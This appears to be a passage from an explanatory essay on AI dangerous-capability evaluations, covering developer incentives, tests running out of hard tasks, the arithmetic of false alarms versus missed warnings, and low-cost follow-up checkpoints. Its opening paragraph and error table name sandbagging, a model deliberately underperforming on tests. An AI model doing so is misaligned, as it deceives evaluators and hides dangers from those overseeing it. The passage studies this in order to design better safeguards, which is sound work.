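Developers' incentives can distort a proxy in either direction. Developers want high scores on commercial benchmarks, and training for a benchmark can raise the proxy more than the ability. A high score on a safety test may delay a release, so a developer has reason to test half-heartedly or choose tests that the model will fail. The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework requires either a way to overcome sandbagging or a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. Outside evaluators with hidden tasks can reduce the distortions caused by developers' incentives, provided the developer gives them enough access.

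Finally, tests run out of hard tasks. An alert set above the highest level a test can measure will never go off, and a new test has no history for estimating the pace of progress. Developers then have to rely more on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. According to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the company calls the wider problem a "zone of ambiguity", in which thresholds set in advance did not work as clear triggers for action.

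These objections are a good reason not to treat a low score as proof of safety, but they give developers less reason to ignore a high one. Most of them concern how far away the danger is, and a developer can start investigating without knowing that.

### False alarms and missed warnings

How early a developer should raise the alarm depends on the harm from a false alarm, F, and the harm from a missed warning, M. The developer should raise it when the chance of crossing the danger level before the next test exceeds F / (F + M). If a missed warning does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, that threshold is 1 in 21, or about 5%. Of the alarms raised at exactly that threshold, 20 in 21 would be false.

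A false alarm can delay a useful model and take researchers away from other safety work. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams less time for thorough tests and better methods, and in 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. It also argues that if one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development. If so, pausing alone would do some harm even when the alarm is correct. A missed warning can be much worse, because a developer can't recall a model that someone has stolen or whose weights it has published.

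The expected direction of each error helps to decide how much to trust a quiet proxy:

| Source of error | More likely result |
| --- | --- |
| Milestones leave out routes that the agent can use | Missed warning |
| Attackers have better tools or bigger budgets than the evaluators | Missed warning |
| The model underperforms on purpose | Missed warning |
| The test has no tasks hard enough to show further progress | Missed warning |
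| The buffer assumes an older, slower pace | Missed warning |
| A high average hides one very hard step | False alarm |
| Training raises the measured score more than the ability | False alarm |

A hidden hard step can cause a false alarm and then a missed warning. The average score sets off an alarm, but the agent keeps failing, so the developer raises the alert threshold. Then a new model learns the missing step and succeeds on most attempts, but its average score hardly moves and stays below the new threshold. Before raising the threshold after a false alarm, a developer should find out which step stopped the agent and test that step separately.

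Developers can tolerate many false alarms if the first response takes little effort. In 2024, Anthropic turned one of its thresholds, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help, into a "checkpoint" that prompts further tests and faster preparation instead of automatic safeguards. OpenAI's follow-up tests have the same purpose. If a false alarm leads only to a month of testing, the developer can set the first alert level very low and keep the more burdensome measures for models where it can't rule out the danger after follow-up tests. The follow-up has to be fast enough, though, because if models improve twice as quickly, a month of testing uses up twice as much of the buffer.
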